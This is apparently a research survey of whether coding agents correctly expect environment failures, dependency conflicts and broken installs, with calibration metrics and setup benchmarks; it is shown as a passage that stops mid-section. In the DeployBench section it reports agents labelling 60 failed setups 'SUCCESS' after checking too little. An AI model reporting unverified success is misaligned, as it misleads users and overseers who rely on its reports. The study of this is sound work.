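# Do coding agents expect failure? Calibration about environment failures, dependency conflicts and broken installs

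## How software environments fail and how calibration is measured

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. It runs a command or makes an edit, reads the result, and chooses the next step. Before an agent can test or repair a program, it usually has to get the program running. A program runs only inside an environment, meaning the operating system, system libraries, language version, packages, settings, network and services around it. An environment failure is one caused by the environment rather than the program's logic. The agent starts with partial knowledge of the environment and learns the rest mostly by running commands, some of which fail.

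People also run into environment failures. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) studied failures reported by users of open-source language models and traced 45.7% of them to the environment and infrastructure. Incompatible libraries accounted for 151 cases, and one wrong version could cause a crash or any of several other symptoms.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. An agent that succeeds at a third of its installs, and expects to succeed at a third, is calibrated even though it fails often, and a supervisor can plan around it. Coding agents are suspected of expecting success more often than they achieve it, perhaps because they learned from documentation in which commands mostly work. Testing this requires some knowledge of where installs break, and measures that can separate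 bias from bad luck.

### One install from start to finish

In *EnvBench*, Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues (2025) built about the simplest agent that can try to set up a small Python project and run its tests. The model has one tool, which runs a shell command and returns its output. It gets at most 30 rounds, and each command may run for up to 360 seconds. If the output exceeds 5,000 characters, the tool keeps only the beginning and the end, so an error in the middle of a long build log may never reach the model.

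The agent starts with the README and the manifest, the file that lists the packages the project needs (its dependencies). In Python the manifest is often requirements.txt or pyproject.toml. The instructions may be wrong or missing. *EnvBench* cites a survey in which 68% of developers called incomplete documentation of installation and release a significant issue. The agent may also overlook what the files do contain. For example, Tablib, a library for tabular data, specifies Python 3.9 or later in its pyproject.toml, but one of the agents in *EnvBench* chose Python 3.8.18 and the wrong installer, and its script stopped with an error.

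Next, the agent runs a command such as `pip install -r requirements.txt`. Pip is a package manager, a program that fetches packages and everything they depend on. It first has to resolve versions, which means finding one version of each package so that all the requirements are met. According to pip's *Dependency Resolution* guide, pip tries the newest version of a package, then the newest version of each package it needs, and goes back to try an older one when two choices conflict. The search can find a working set, or it can end in an error because no such set exists or because the search went too deep. A slow search may also hit the agent's time limit.

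Reading the manifest is not always enough to predict whether dependencies will resolve. Version resolution is NP-hard, so in practice the work can grow very rapidly with the number of packages. According to pip's *More on Dependency Resolution*, pip also starts without the full set of requirements. It has to download a package to find out what that package requires, and if the package comes as source code, pip has to build it first.

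Pip then installs what it has chosen. Many packages come as wheels, archives whose compiled parts are already built. If no wheel fits the machine, pip must compile the source, which requires compilers and system libraries that pip does not supply. If one of them is missing or configured in an unexpected way, the most likely result, according to pypackaging-native's *native dependencies* page, is "a build failure halfway through". Older packages can also fail to install on newer versions of Python. Python 3.12, for example, removed distutils, an old packaging module that some packages still depend on. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) tested the library versions that language models specify for the code they write. When the models wrote the versions into the code, it counted between 8 and 134 install failures per model from the removal of distutils alone.

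When the command ends, it returns an exit code, which by convention is zero for success. But a zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *HerAgent* that a package manager can report only that a package installed correctly, not that the version is right for the project or that the package will work with others installed later. In their example, DataHub, a project that combines Java, Python and a web frontend, an agent installed version 17 of Node, the JavaScript runtime, without error at its seventh step. That version ships with an encryption library that no longer supports what the frontend needs, and the failure appeared only at step fourteen.

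The last step is to run the program, or at least its tests. A pass can still mislead, because an agent that makes repairs by hand leaves traces on the machine, such as a variable it set, a file in the package cache or a directory it changed. Li and colleagues therefore accept a setup only if the recorded steps also work in a clean container, an isolated system with a stated minimum of software. In one experiment, they stopped their agent from writing its repairs back into the setup script. 66.7% of the setups then passed every check on the live machine, but 37.0% passed when they replayed the script from scratch.

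### What an agent could have known beforehand

For judging forecasts, the useful way to sort these failures is by what was knowable before the command ran.

Some failures are visible in the project's files or in the published requirements of its packages. For example, version 2.0 of NumPy, the numerical library under much of scientific Python, changed the binary interface that compiled packages use. Before the release, the NumPy developers asked the maintainers of such packages to declare the requirement `numpy<2.0`. Other packages now support only the new series, and NumPy's *For downstream package authors* shows how to declare `numpy>=2.0` for them. A project that needs one package of each sort has a dependency conflict because no version of NumPy meets both requirements, and pip will stop and list the two conflicting packages. An agent that looked up both requirements would know this without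 running anything. Such conflicts are common where models choose the versions. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* found them to be the leading cause of failed installs for every model it tested, with 84 to 249 cases per model.

Other failures are visible only on the machine. In one case that Li and colleagues collected, the Python package sounddevice had installed properly, but importing it raised an error because PortAudio, a system library for sound, was missing. Python manifests have no standard field for such a dependency. *PEP 725* (Gedam, Rodríguez-Guerra and Gommers, 2023) proposes adding one and describes missing external dependencies as the most likely cause of build failures. For now, these dependencies are listed in each package's installation notes, which tend to go out of date. An agent can still check for the library, often with a single command, but it has to think of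 doing so.

Installs can also fail because of events outside the project and the machine. The network may be down, or a release may no longer be available. Maintainers can "yank" a broken release from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to PyPI's *Yanking* page, installers then skip it unless the project asks for exactly that version, so a project with a looser requirement quietly gets a different one. New releases can also break projects. DevClass' *NumPy 2.0 rolled out* reports that Ax, an experimentation platform from Facebook, was one of the first projects to break when it received the new version through its dependencies, and quotes a developer whose automated tests failed for the same reason. Inspecting only the project's files or only the machine would have given no warning. An agent can at most leave some room for such events in its estimate.

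In the fourth kind, silent failure, the install exits with code zero but the program does not work. This category includes such failures whatever their cause, so the PortAudio case also belongs here. Another example is a package compiled against NumPy 1 and installed alongside NumPy 2. The Ohio Supercomputer Center (OSC) warns its users that such a package may install and then stop with an ImportError. Silent failures can outnumber those that report an error. *PIPer* (2025) examined 40 setup scripts that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had written in a single attempt. Two were correct, 16 stopped with an error, and 22 ran to the end but left unresolved imports.

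The gap is even wider in *EnvBench*. The best agent there, also on GPT-4o, produced scripts that exited with zero for 310 of 329 Python projects, but only 22 of the projects had all their imports in place. The contrast is less stark than it looks, because the researchers assembled each script from commands that had already exited with zero, and because the import check is strict. Only two-thirds of the scripts that two professional developers wrote for 30 of the projects passed it. Import checks can also be too lenient. *ResearchEnvBench* (2026), which tested agents on research code, found environments where the packages were installed, the imports largely resolved and the GPUs were visible, but the project's own training or inference command still failed.

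The frequency of each kind of failure is hard to establish. Li and colleagues classified 904 failure records from their own agent by cause. Incomplete dependencies made up 45.6% and dependency conflicts 17.5%. Faulty scripts and badly chosen checks, which are the agent's own mistakes and hardly environment failures, made up 12.5% each. Missing system tools accounted for 6.3%, an unsuitable language version or build tool for 4.6%, and incomplete test setup for 1.0%. These shares don't show how many failures the agent could have foreseen, since an "incomplete dependency" may be one that the manifest lists and the agent skipped, or one that nobody had written down. The researchers had already excluded 115 of the original 1,019 records, about 11%, because the cause was external (a network or API failure, missing credentials, a full disk or absent hardware). That exclusion is sensible for studying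 setup agents, but it removes some of the cases relevant to whether agents allow for bad luck.

### Assumption, prediction, estimate, report

An agent can be too hopeful about an install at four points, and the evidence on one says little about the others.

A coding agent may assume that something, such as a compiler, is already present. Agents rarely state these assumptions, so researchers measure them by counting what the agent leaves out, such as the step in a script that would install PortAudio.

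A coding agent may predict that a command will work. Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) test such predictions directly in *GlobeBench*. They give a model the session history and the next action, ask it to predict the environment's response, and compare the prediction with what real execution returned. A model in this role is called a world model.

An agent may estimate its chance of finishing the whole task. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) show a model the description of a terminal task and ask it to estimate that chance, from 0 to 1, before it starts work. They ask five times and take the mean. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collect such estimates before the work, at three points during it, and afterwards from a second agent, built on the same model, that reviews the result.

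A coding agent may also report, unprompted, that the install worked. This is the statement most users act on, and it usually comes with no probability attached.

A model's forecast of success can differ widely from its judgment of the finished attempts, as an example from Suvarna and colleagues shows. On a task called mlflow-register, the small model Qwen3.5-9B put its chance of success at 18%. It solved the task in 1 of 32 attempts, so its estimate was too high, but it was right that success was unlikely. When the researchers then had the same model judge those 32 attempts, it scored 31 of them as successes.

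### Measuring calibration

A single outcome cannot refute a probability. On another of these tasks, Qwen3.5-9B and the much larger GLM-5.2 both estimated that they had an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts, close to its estimate, while Qwen3.5-9B never solved it. With only one attempt each, this difference might not have appeared. All the usual measures of calibration are therefore calculated over many forecasts.

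Write $p_i$ for the probability that an agent gives to install $i$, and $y_i$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the install works and 0 if it fails. There are $n$ installs. Overconfidence is the mean forecast minus the base rate, the share of attempts that succeed:

$$\text{Overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

A positive value means that the agent expected too much. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between forecast and outcome, and lower is better:

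$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups the forecasts into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar probability (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on). Within each bin it compares the mean forecast $\bar p_m$ with the share of successes $\bar y_m$, and it averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\bar p_m - \bar y_m\bigr|$$

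The last measure, AUROC, leaves the size of the numbers aside and concerns only their order. Take every pair made of one install that succeeded and one that failed. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the success had the higher forecast, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{+}\,n_{-}} \sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0} \Bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i>p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i=p_j]\Bigr)$$

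Here $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ are the numbers of successes and failures, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 means perfect sorting, and 0.5 is chance. The ability to give successes higher forecasts than failures is called discrimination.

For example, if an agent gives each of ten installs a 90% chance of success and six succeed, the mean forecast is 0.90 and the base rate is 0.60, so the agent is overconfident by 30 points. All ten forecasts fall into one bin, so ECE is also 0.30. For the Brier score, each of the six successes contributes $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ and each of the four failures contributes $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$. The total is 3.30, or 0.33 per install. The table compares this agent with three others that face the same ten installs.

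| Forecasts for ten installs, six of which succeed | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every install | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% for every install | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five (four succeed), 40% for five (two succeed) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 99% for the six that succeed, 95% for the four that fail | +0.37 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The constant 60% forecast is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless for supervision, because a user can expect four failures in ten but can't tell which four to check. The agent in the last row gives estimates that are far too high, yet anyone who noticed the pattern could identify every failure by looking for 95%. Rescaling the estimates is enough to correct a forecaster like this, but no correction can produce a ranking from a constant forecast.

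Each of these measures has a limitation. Overconfidence can average out to zero even when the forecasts are poorly calibrated. If five installs get a 90% forecast and five get 30%, and three succeed in each group, the average forecast matches the success rate, but ECE is 0.30. ECE ignores the direction of errors, so it cannot show by itself whether they lean towards success. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the difficulty of the tasks. For a constant forecast of 90% when 60% of installs succeed, it is the sum of the base rate's uncertainty, $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, and the squared overconfidence, $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Always forecasting the base rate would score 0.24 on these tasks but 0.09 on tasks where 90% of installs succeed, so Brier scores from easy and hard task sets are not comparable.

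Sample size also matters. If each of an agent's ten installs had a 90% chance of succeeding, six or fewer would succeed about 1.3% of the time, so that result would be fair evidence against the 90% estimate. This calculation assumes the installs are independent, but one network outage can make all ten fail. Estimating AUROC takes even more data. With 100 coding tasks per model, Kaddour and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.62 for one agent, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.75, so the agent might have been no better than chance at telling success from failure.

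### Errors towards success, and the base rate

The question about agents is whether they wrongly expect success more often than they wrongly expect failure, and compared with what base rate. The base rate is easy to forget, but it can change the answer.

Saban and colleagues provide a case in point. Two rates describe the errors of a model that predicts commands. The false-success rate is the share of really failing commands that the model expects to succeed, and the false-error rate is the share of really successful ones that it expects to fail. Over 20 models, *GlobeBench* puts the first at 6.58% and the second at 1.21%, which looks like a fivefold lean towards success. But only 155 of its 1,632 test items end in an error. Multiplied out, the rates come to roughly 200 false successes and 360 false errors. By rate the models err towards success, and by count they err towards failure. (The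 items also range over games, business tools and dialogue, and few resemble an install.)

Neither figure is enough to show whether the models are biased. If 95 in 100 commands succeed, a forecaster that gives every command a 95% chance of success is perfectly calibrated. But if it had to answer yes or no, it would predict success every time, so it would never raise a false alarm and would miss every failure, giving it a false-success rate of 100%.

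For whole tasks too, splitting estimates by outcome doesn't show whether agents are calibrated. Kaddour and colleagues report that 62% of their agents' estimates on failing tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the estimates on passing tasks were below 0.3. One of their models succeeded at 22% of its tasks. If it had estimated 22% every time, it would have been calibrated, yet all its estimates on passing tasks would have been below 0.3 and none on failing tasks would have been 0.7 or higher. The evidence of overconfidence is the gap between the average estimate and the success rate. After the work was done, that model's mean estimate was 77%.

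When the success rate is 22%, an agent can also overestimate it by up to 78 points but underestimate it by at most 22. Even random guesses will therefore look overconfident on a hard benchmark and underconfident on an easy one. Setup benchmarks tend to be deliberately hard. Eliseeva and colleagues ran a simple fixed script on their candidate projects and removed those it could set up, including 62 of the 391 in Python. An agent that expects a typical mix of projects will look too optimistic on the ones that remain. How much of that error a user would see depends on how many of their own projects are easy to set up.

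## How often agents succeed at setting up software

Published success rates for agents that set up software range from about 1% to 94%. Better models explain part of that range. The rest comes from how researchers choose the projects, how many attempts they allow and what they accept as a working setup. Researchers should therefore compare an agent's expectations with the success rate for the same kind of project, number of attempts and test.

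Most setup benchmarks follow the same procedure. The researchers choose a repository (the folder of files that makes up a project) and fix it at one revision. They copy it onto a machine with a known, minimal set of software and give the agent a limited time or number of steps to set it up. The agent produces a shell script, a Dockerfile (instructions for building a container) or a configured machine, which the researchers then test. *EnvPilot* (2026) criticises an earlier benchmark, ExecutionAgent, for not fixing revisions, because its results drift over time as the projects change. Even with a fixed revision, the packages that a project downloads can change between runs.

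The success rate also depends on what is already installed on the starting machine. *EnvBench* machines already have six versions of Python, or Java with its usual build tools. They also have Google's Android development kit, because every approach struggled to install it in early trials. Other benchmarks start from a cloud machine without even a graphics driver.

### EnvBench

Eliseeva and colleagues wanted active projects that are hard to set up. They started with 2,590 Python repositories and 1,688 in Java or Kotlin, which run on the Java virtual machine (JVM). Each had at least 1,000 commits, ten contributors and ten stars on GitHub. They removed projects that had no recognised dependency file or several competing ones, and projects that came with Docker files. They also removed projects that a simple fixed script could set up, including 309 JVM projects. This left 329 Python and 665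 JVM repositories.

For Python, the test uses Pyright, a program that reads code without running it. Pyright lists every import it cannot match to an installed package, and a setup passes only if the list is empty. To pass, a JVM project must compile with its own build tool, Maven or Gradle.

The researchers tried three approaches, each with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. In the simplest, the model receives the README, the configuration files and a directory listing, and writes a setup script in a single request. The second is an adapted version of an agent called Installamatic, without its repair rounds, which searches the documentation and then writes the script. The third is the shell agent from the earlier walkthrough, which receives the output of every command it runs.

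| Approach | Model | Python (329) | JVM (665) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | GPT-4o | 5.5% | 8.6% |
| Single request | GPT-4o-mini | 4.6% | 11.1% |
| Installamatic, without repair | GPT-4o | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| Installamatic, without repair | GPT-4o-mini | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| Shell agent | GPT-4o | 6.7% | 29.5% |
| Shell agent | GPT-4o-mini | 5.5% | 26.8% |

Seeing the output of commands helped a great deal on JVM projects. With GPT-4o, 82% of the shell agent's scripts for these projects ran to the end without an error, compared with 19% of the single-request scripts. Scripts from the other two approaches failed most often because they called tools that weren't installed. The shell agent could also call a missing tool, but it saw the error and could install the tool or choose another. On Python projects the shell agent gained little, perhaps because a missing import causes no error until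 the code runs.

These scores describe only the difficult projects. If the best agent had also set up every project that the fixed script could handle, its success rate over the whole pool would have been about 21% for Python and 52% for the JVM. Some of the Python projects may be impossible to pass. The professional developers' scripts failed in a third of cases, partly because of obsolete Python 2 modules and imports that the code resolves only when it runs. But no agent passed more than three of the same 30 projects.

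The models in the table date from 2024, and later results are higher. In a paper from February 2026, Li and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 96 of the Python repositories. It passed nine when it wrote scripts without feedback and had five attempts at each repository. Their agent, HerAgent, which used the same model but could run commands and repair its script, passed 42 with one attempt at each.

### Benchmarks that use a project's own tests

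Installamatic's benchmark, by Milliken, Kang and Yoo, has 40 popular Python projects. The agent uses each project's documentation to write a Dockerfile, and the setup counts as a success if at least one of the project's tests passes. ExecutionAgent, by Bouzenia and Pradel, covers 50 projects in several languages and sets a stricter standard, since the numbers of passed, failed and skipped tests have to match those in the project's own automated testing logs. Repo2Run is larger, with 420 Python repositories, and more lenient. It requires only that the container builds and that pytest, the usual Python test runner, can find the tests.

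SetupBench, by Arora, Jang and Moghaddam, has 93 tasks, some of which go beyond installing packages to starting a database or configuring background services. Every task ends with a command meant to show that the system is ready for its intended use.

The first results on these benchmarks varied widely. Installamatic's agent set up 21 of 40 projects in at least one of ten attempts. ExecutionAgent set up 33 of 50, and Repo2Run set up 86% of 420. General-purpose agents did much worse, setting up 8% of ExecutionAgent's projects and 9% of Repo2Run's. On the 54 SetupBench tasks that involve a repository, the general coding agent OpenHands succeeded on 46% with GPT-4.1 and 57% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

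Much of the agents' success came from repairing failed attempts. According to figures that Li and colleagues collected from the original papers, ExecutionAgent's success rate rises from 10% in a single attempt to 66% with the full system, and Repo2Run's rises from 22% to 86%. The forecast chance of success should therefore be much higher for an agent that can read errors and try again than for a script written in advance.

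The newest scores on all four benchmarks come from HerAgent with GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. Li and colleagues ran it three times on every repository and counted a repository as solved if any run succeeded. Their counts also give the average success rate for a single run and the share of repositories solved in all three runs.

| Benchmark (repositories) | At least one of three runs | Average single run | All three runs |
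|---|---|---|---|
| Repo2Run (420) | 94% | 82% | 61% |
| Installamatic (40) | 93% | 80% | 55% |
| SetupBench, repository tasks (54) | 91% | 73% | 46% |
| ExecutionAgent (50) | 80% | 67% | 46% |

The first column gives the published headline figures, and the second gives the success rates a user should expect when an agent tries only once. An agent that forecast the headline figure for each attempt would be overconfident by 12 to 18 points.

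None of these collections is a random sample of software. Two projects that needed working environments for other purposes come closer. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, collected programming tasks from more than 30,000 Python repositories. A language model read each project's installation files and wrote up to three sets of instructions, which it could correct after an error. This produced a working setup for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) reports correct environments for 20–30% of repositories at the historical revisions its benchmark required. Both pipelines were designed to use few computing resources. Badertdinov and colleagues also tried an interactive agent, which sometimes configured environments better but used far more computing resources. Their 31% therefore probably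 understates what an agent could achieve with more effort.

### DeployBench

Research code is harder to set up because its authors often stop maintaining it after publication. CSR-Bench, by Xiao and colleagues, tests whether agents can deploy computer science repositories, prepare the data and run the experiments. It measures success largely by general signals, such as whether the commands execute. DeployBench, by Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), instead requires the environment to run one particular experiment from the paper that the code accompanies.

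The 51 tasks come from papers published between 2008 and 2025. Twenty-five are in machine learning, 19 in computer systems and seven in scientific computing. The agent receives the paper, the code and a fresh cloud machine, and may not use Docker. Twenty-two tasks need a graphics processor, whose drivers the agent must install, and five require the agent to build a Linux kernel and start it in a virtual machine. Time limits run from 10 to 60 minutes.

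A hidden program then tests the machine. It runs a short version of the experiment, such as one round of training, and looks for crashes, missing packages and compilation errors. If it finds none, it checks for the specific outputs the experiment should produce. The researchers wrote a reference setup for each of the 51 tasks, and all passed, so the tasks can be solved.

Wang and colleagues ran five models in OpenHands, once on each of 51 tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 26 tasks (51%), DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 24 (47%), Gemini-3.1-Pro solved 14 (27%), Grok-4.20 solved 6 (12%) and GPT-5.4-Mini solved 4 (8%). A forecast of 50% success would have been nearly right for GPT-5.3-Codex but more than 40 percentage points too high for GPT-5.4-Mini.

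Human ratings of difficulty only partly predicted whether GPT-5.3-Codex would succeed. The researchers who had built the reference setups labelled each task easy, medium or hard, and the agent solved 67% of the easy tasks, 45% of the medium ones and 47% of the hard ones. Some successes required substantial programming. SILT, a data store from 2011, relies on an old version of a library for parallel programs. GPT-5.3-Codex got it to build by writing a 52-line file that translates the old interface into modern C++ and changing eight other source files.

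Of the 255 runs, 181 failed. The general checks caught 82 of these failures, and the other 99 appeared only when the program checked for the experiment's outputs. In 102 of the failed runs, the agent stopped on its own, before running out of time or steps.

The instructions also required the agent to label the setup a success, partial or failed. Agents labelled 60 of the 102 failed runs "SUCCESS". Across all models, agents also ended 59 runs that passed, and labelled one of those partial. So among the runs that agents ended themselves, 60 success reports were false and at most 58 were true. The models differed sharply. The setup passed in 20 of the 25 runs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended itself, and in three of 45 for GPT-5.4-Mini, although GPT-5.4-Mini labelled 20 of its failures partial.

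Wang and colleagues attribute these errors to agents checking the wrong thing, or too little, before they stop. The prompt probably contributed, because it called for "a simple smoke test", such as a small demo, rather than the full experiments. The hidden program applied a stricter standard, so an agent could follow the instruction, see its test pass and report success in good faith. Some of the 60 false reports may therefore reflect an unclear definition of success more than overconfidence.

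### Diagnosis, repair and the final script

*DeployBench* shows how attempts end, but not where an agent first goes wrong. In *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*, Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the steps by planting errors in installation instructions. They took 323 repositories with working READMEs and had two language models insert mistakes. One altered README says that Python 3.6 is supported when the project needs 3.8. The researchers kept an error only if a setup script based on the faulty README failed and checks by a model and by people confirmed it. The resulting benchmark, EnConda-Bench, contains 4,201 READMEs with 9,471 errors.

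The agent has to name the type of each error, describe it, propose a fix and write a script that sets up the project. A language model compares the descriptions and fixes with the known answers. The script succeeds if the environment builds and the test files run correctly. These are the results for Claude 4 on its own and inside two agents:

| Agent | Error described correctly | Correct fix proposed | Script works |
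|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4, single request | 45.1% | 28.5% | 3.1% |
| OpenHands with Claude 4 | 54.2% | 36.1% | 10.6% |
| Repo2Run with Claude 4 | 52.2% | 47.3% | 22.9% |

Agents describe errors better than they repair them. Kuang and colleagues see another bottleneck between knowing the fix and producing a working script, but much of that drop could occur because the fix rate counts single errors, while a script has to overcome every error in its README. A README contains 2.25 errors on average. With two errors and an independent 47.3% chance of fixing each, an agent would fix both 22% of the time, which is almost exactly Repo2Run's result. For Claude 4 on its own, the same calculation gives 8%, well above the 3.1% it achieved, so its scripts probably introduce further faults. The benchmark measures planning only together with execution, in the last column.

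The models also reported too many errors. On its own, GPT-4.1 found 90.6% of the error types present, but only 33.4% of those it reported were correct. That is about 2.7 reports for each real error. This apparent pessimism may be specific to the task, which was to look for errors. A model may read a README quite differently when a user simply asks it to install the project.

### What counts as a success

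A success rate can depend more on the test used than on the agent. In *EnvBench*, the best agent's JVM scripts exited with code zero for 547 of 665 projects, but only 196 projects compiled. In Python, 94% exited with code zero, but only 7% passed the check for resolved imports.

As many projects can fail at later stages. In their February paper, Li and colleagues applied three tests to HerAgent's setups of 122 repositories from Repo2Run. About 120 installed, and 110 could run a test command, but only 55 could run the program itself or a test of the whole system. On Installamatic's 40 projects, the numbers were 36, 34 and 25. The second test is weak, since a setup can pass it by running a command that only prints a version number. The third may be too strict for projects with little to launch, so part of the drop from 110 to 55 may not be the agent's fault.

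Checking imports without running the code can also be too lenient. In *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026), 90% of 100 *EnvBench* repositories passed Pyright, but only 38% passed when a second agent tried the imports inside the container.

Running a project's tests is a more demanding check, but a broken environment can distort the result. If a package is missing, the test runner may fail to find some of the tests, so the score covers only those it found. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) avoids this by first establishing how many tests each repository has. The benchmark introduced in *EnvAgent* (2026) replaces the single verdict with 2,108 weighted checks across 54 repositories. It is also named ENVBENCH but is unrelated to the one by Eliseeva and colleagues.

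Stricter tests take more resources to run, which affects what results are available. *MEnvAgent* (2026) compares five earlier benchmarks and lists two, *EnvBench* and Repo2Run, as not executing tests. These two cover the most repositories, so the largest samples provide the weakest evidence that the software works.

One task in *DeployBench* shows how the same setup can meet one criterion for success and fail another. AdaLoRA is a method for adapting language models, and its repository contains a small package called loralib. An agent running GPT-5.3-Codex installed the package, wrote a test with a toy model, saw it pass and recorded a success. The hidden program then ran the AdaLoRA paper's training script, which stopped at once because another package, huggingface_hub, was missing.

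### Kinds of failure

In *DeployBench*, at least one model failed on 50 of the 51 tasks. Missing packages and version conflicts were among the most common causes, as in HerAgent's records. Wang and colleagues found problems with packages or their versions in 41 of those 50 tasks, and problems compiling non-Python code also in 41. Graphics drivers played a part in 23, as did missing or misplaced output files, and virtual machines or system services played a part in 19.

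The studies disagree more about how often the underlying system causes failures. Missing system tools and unsuitable language versions together make up only 11% of HerAgent's failures, but they were among the causes that stood out in a small sample of failed scripts examined by Eliseeva and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from the projects, since *DeployBench* includes kernels and decade-old C++ and Repo2Run consists of Python repositories. The studies also count differently, as Li and colleagues gave each failure one main cause, while Wang and colleagues counted every problem that appeared in any failed run of a task. The 19 tasks that no model solved had 3.5 kinds of problem on average, so recording only one main cause would leave out most of what went wrong.

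Incomplete test setup accounts for only 1% of HerAgent's final failures, but Li and colleagues found that project dependencies and test tools together made up 65% to 94% of the agent's repairs, depending on the benchmark. Agents seem to run into missing test tools often and usually fix them. An agent that stops after installing the main packages would not reach the point of fixing them.

Researchers can identify stopping too early as a cause of failure only if they record how each run ended. HerAgent's failure categories don't include it, but it describes more than half of the failures in *DeployBench*. It also overlaps with the other causes. In the AdaLoRA run, a package was missing and the agent stopped too early, so either label would be correct.

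### Success rates without forecasts

Eliseeva, Wang, Kuang, Li and their colleagues recorded what agents did, but none of them reports asking an agent beforehand to estimate its chance of success. Their results therefore cannot show whether the agents were overconfident, even where the success rate was as low as GPT-5.4-Mini's 8% in *DeployBench*.

Repeated runs show how much chance is involved. HerAgent ran three times on each of the 54 SetupBench repositories, with the same model and instructions each time. It set up 25 repositories in every run, five in none, and the other 24 in only some runs. For those 24, the right forecast would have been a probability of success between 0% and 100%.

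## Dependencies that agents wrongly assume or leave out

When an agent writes a manifest, it implicitly predicts that the listed packages are enough to run the program on the current machine. Researchers can test this prediction by installing exactly what the manifest lists on a clean machine and running the code. The test shows how often agents are wrong and what they get wrong, but not how confident they were, because a manifest doesn't include a probability.

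A mostly correct dependency list can still leave a project broken. *DI-BENCH* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed the dependency lists from 581 repositories and asked models to restore them from the code. On the smaller Rust projects, GPT-4o found 74% of the dependencies, and 94% of those it listed were correct, but only 11% of the projects then passed their tests. These projects had about 11 dependencies on average, and a single missing one can stop a build.

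### Declared, installed and loaded packages

Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, separate three layers of dependencies. The declared packages, $D_1$, are those in the agent's first manifest. The installed packages, $D_2$, are those the package manager lists after processing the final manifest, including transitive dependencies (packages that other packages need). The loaded packages, $D_3$, are those whose files the program opens during a test run. The researchers identify these by tracing the program's system calls.

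If a manifest lists only pandas, a Python library for tabular data, pip also installs numpy, python-dateutil, pytz, tzdata and six. One declared package becomes six installed ones, so the inflation ratio $|D_2|/|D_1|$ is 6. Three other measures compare the layers with what the program loaded:

$$\text{Phantom} = \frac{|D_1 \setminus D_3|}{|D_1|} \qquad \text{Hidden} = \frac{|D_3 \setminus D_1|}{|D_3|} \qquad \text{Bloat} = \frac{|D_2 \setminus D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

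Phantom packages are declared but never loaded, hidden packages are loaded but never declared, and bloat is packages that are installed but never loaded. Suppose a program declares only pandas, the package manager installs six packages, and the program loads all of them except tzdata. Its phantom rate is 0 because it loads pandas, its hidden rate is 4/5 because it didn't declare four of the five packages it loads, and its bloat rate is 1/6 because it never loads one of the six installed packages.

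The example also shows that a high hidden rate need not mean a bad manifest. Pip fetched the four hidden packages automatically, and the program ran. In the Python projects of Vangala and Malik, the packages most often hidden were six, python-dateutil and pytz, all of which are installed with pandas. The agents did not follow the researchers' instruction to list every transitive dependency, but such omissions rarely stop an install. A better test of the agent's prediction is whether the project runs at the first attempt.

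### Projects that run as delivered

Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, tested whether 300 small projects written by coding agents would run with only the dependencies the agents had listed. They gave the same 100 prompts to Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, each time asking for complete code and a manifest of all dependencies and their versions. They then tried each project on a freshly reset Ubuntu machine without adding or correcting anything. Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran. The rate was 89.2% for Python, 61.9% for JavaScript and 44.0% for Java.

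It would be a mistake to read the remaining 31.7% as an environment-failure rate. Most of the 95 failures came from the code:

| Main cause | Failed projects | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in the code | 50 | 52.6% |
| Output too malformed to process | 16 | 16.8% |
| Other, including version conflicts | 15 | 15.8% |
| Missing dependency | 10 | 10.5% |
| System conflict | 4 | 4.2% |

Missing dependencies and system conflicts together stopped 14 of the 300 projects, or about 5%. Even if all 15 "other" failures were version conflicts, the figure would be below 10%. Dependency failures are hard to separate from code faults, because the code faults include malformed Maven files, which are Java dependency manifests. Some of the 95 projects did run but needed a database or another outside service to work fully.

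The agents' package lists were quite reliable. Only 13 projects (4.3%) left out a package that the code imported. (The paper also gives this share as 13%, which its counts do not support.) An agent that estimated a 95% chance that its list was complete would have been close to calibrated, but the same estimate for the whole project would have been far too high.

### First attempts and repairs

Vangala and Malik's later study added C++ and let the agents repair their work. It used 50 programming tasks, such as encrypting a file or resizing an image, none of which needed an outside service. Each of the three agents did every task in Python, Java, JavaScript and C++, for a total of 600 projects. The paper names the products but not the exact model versions behind them.

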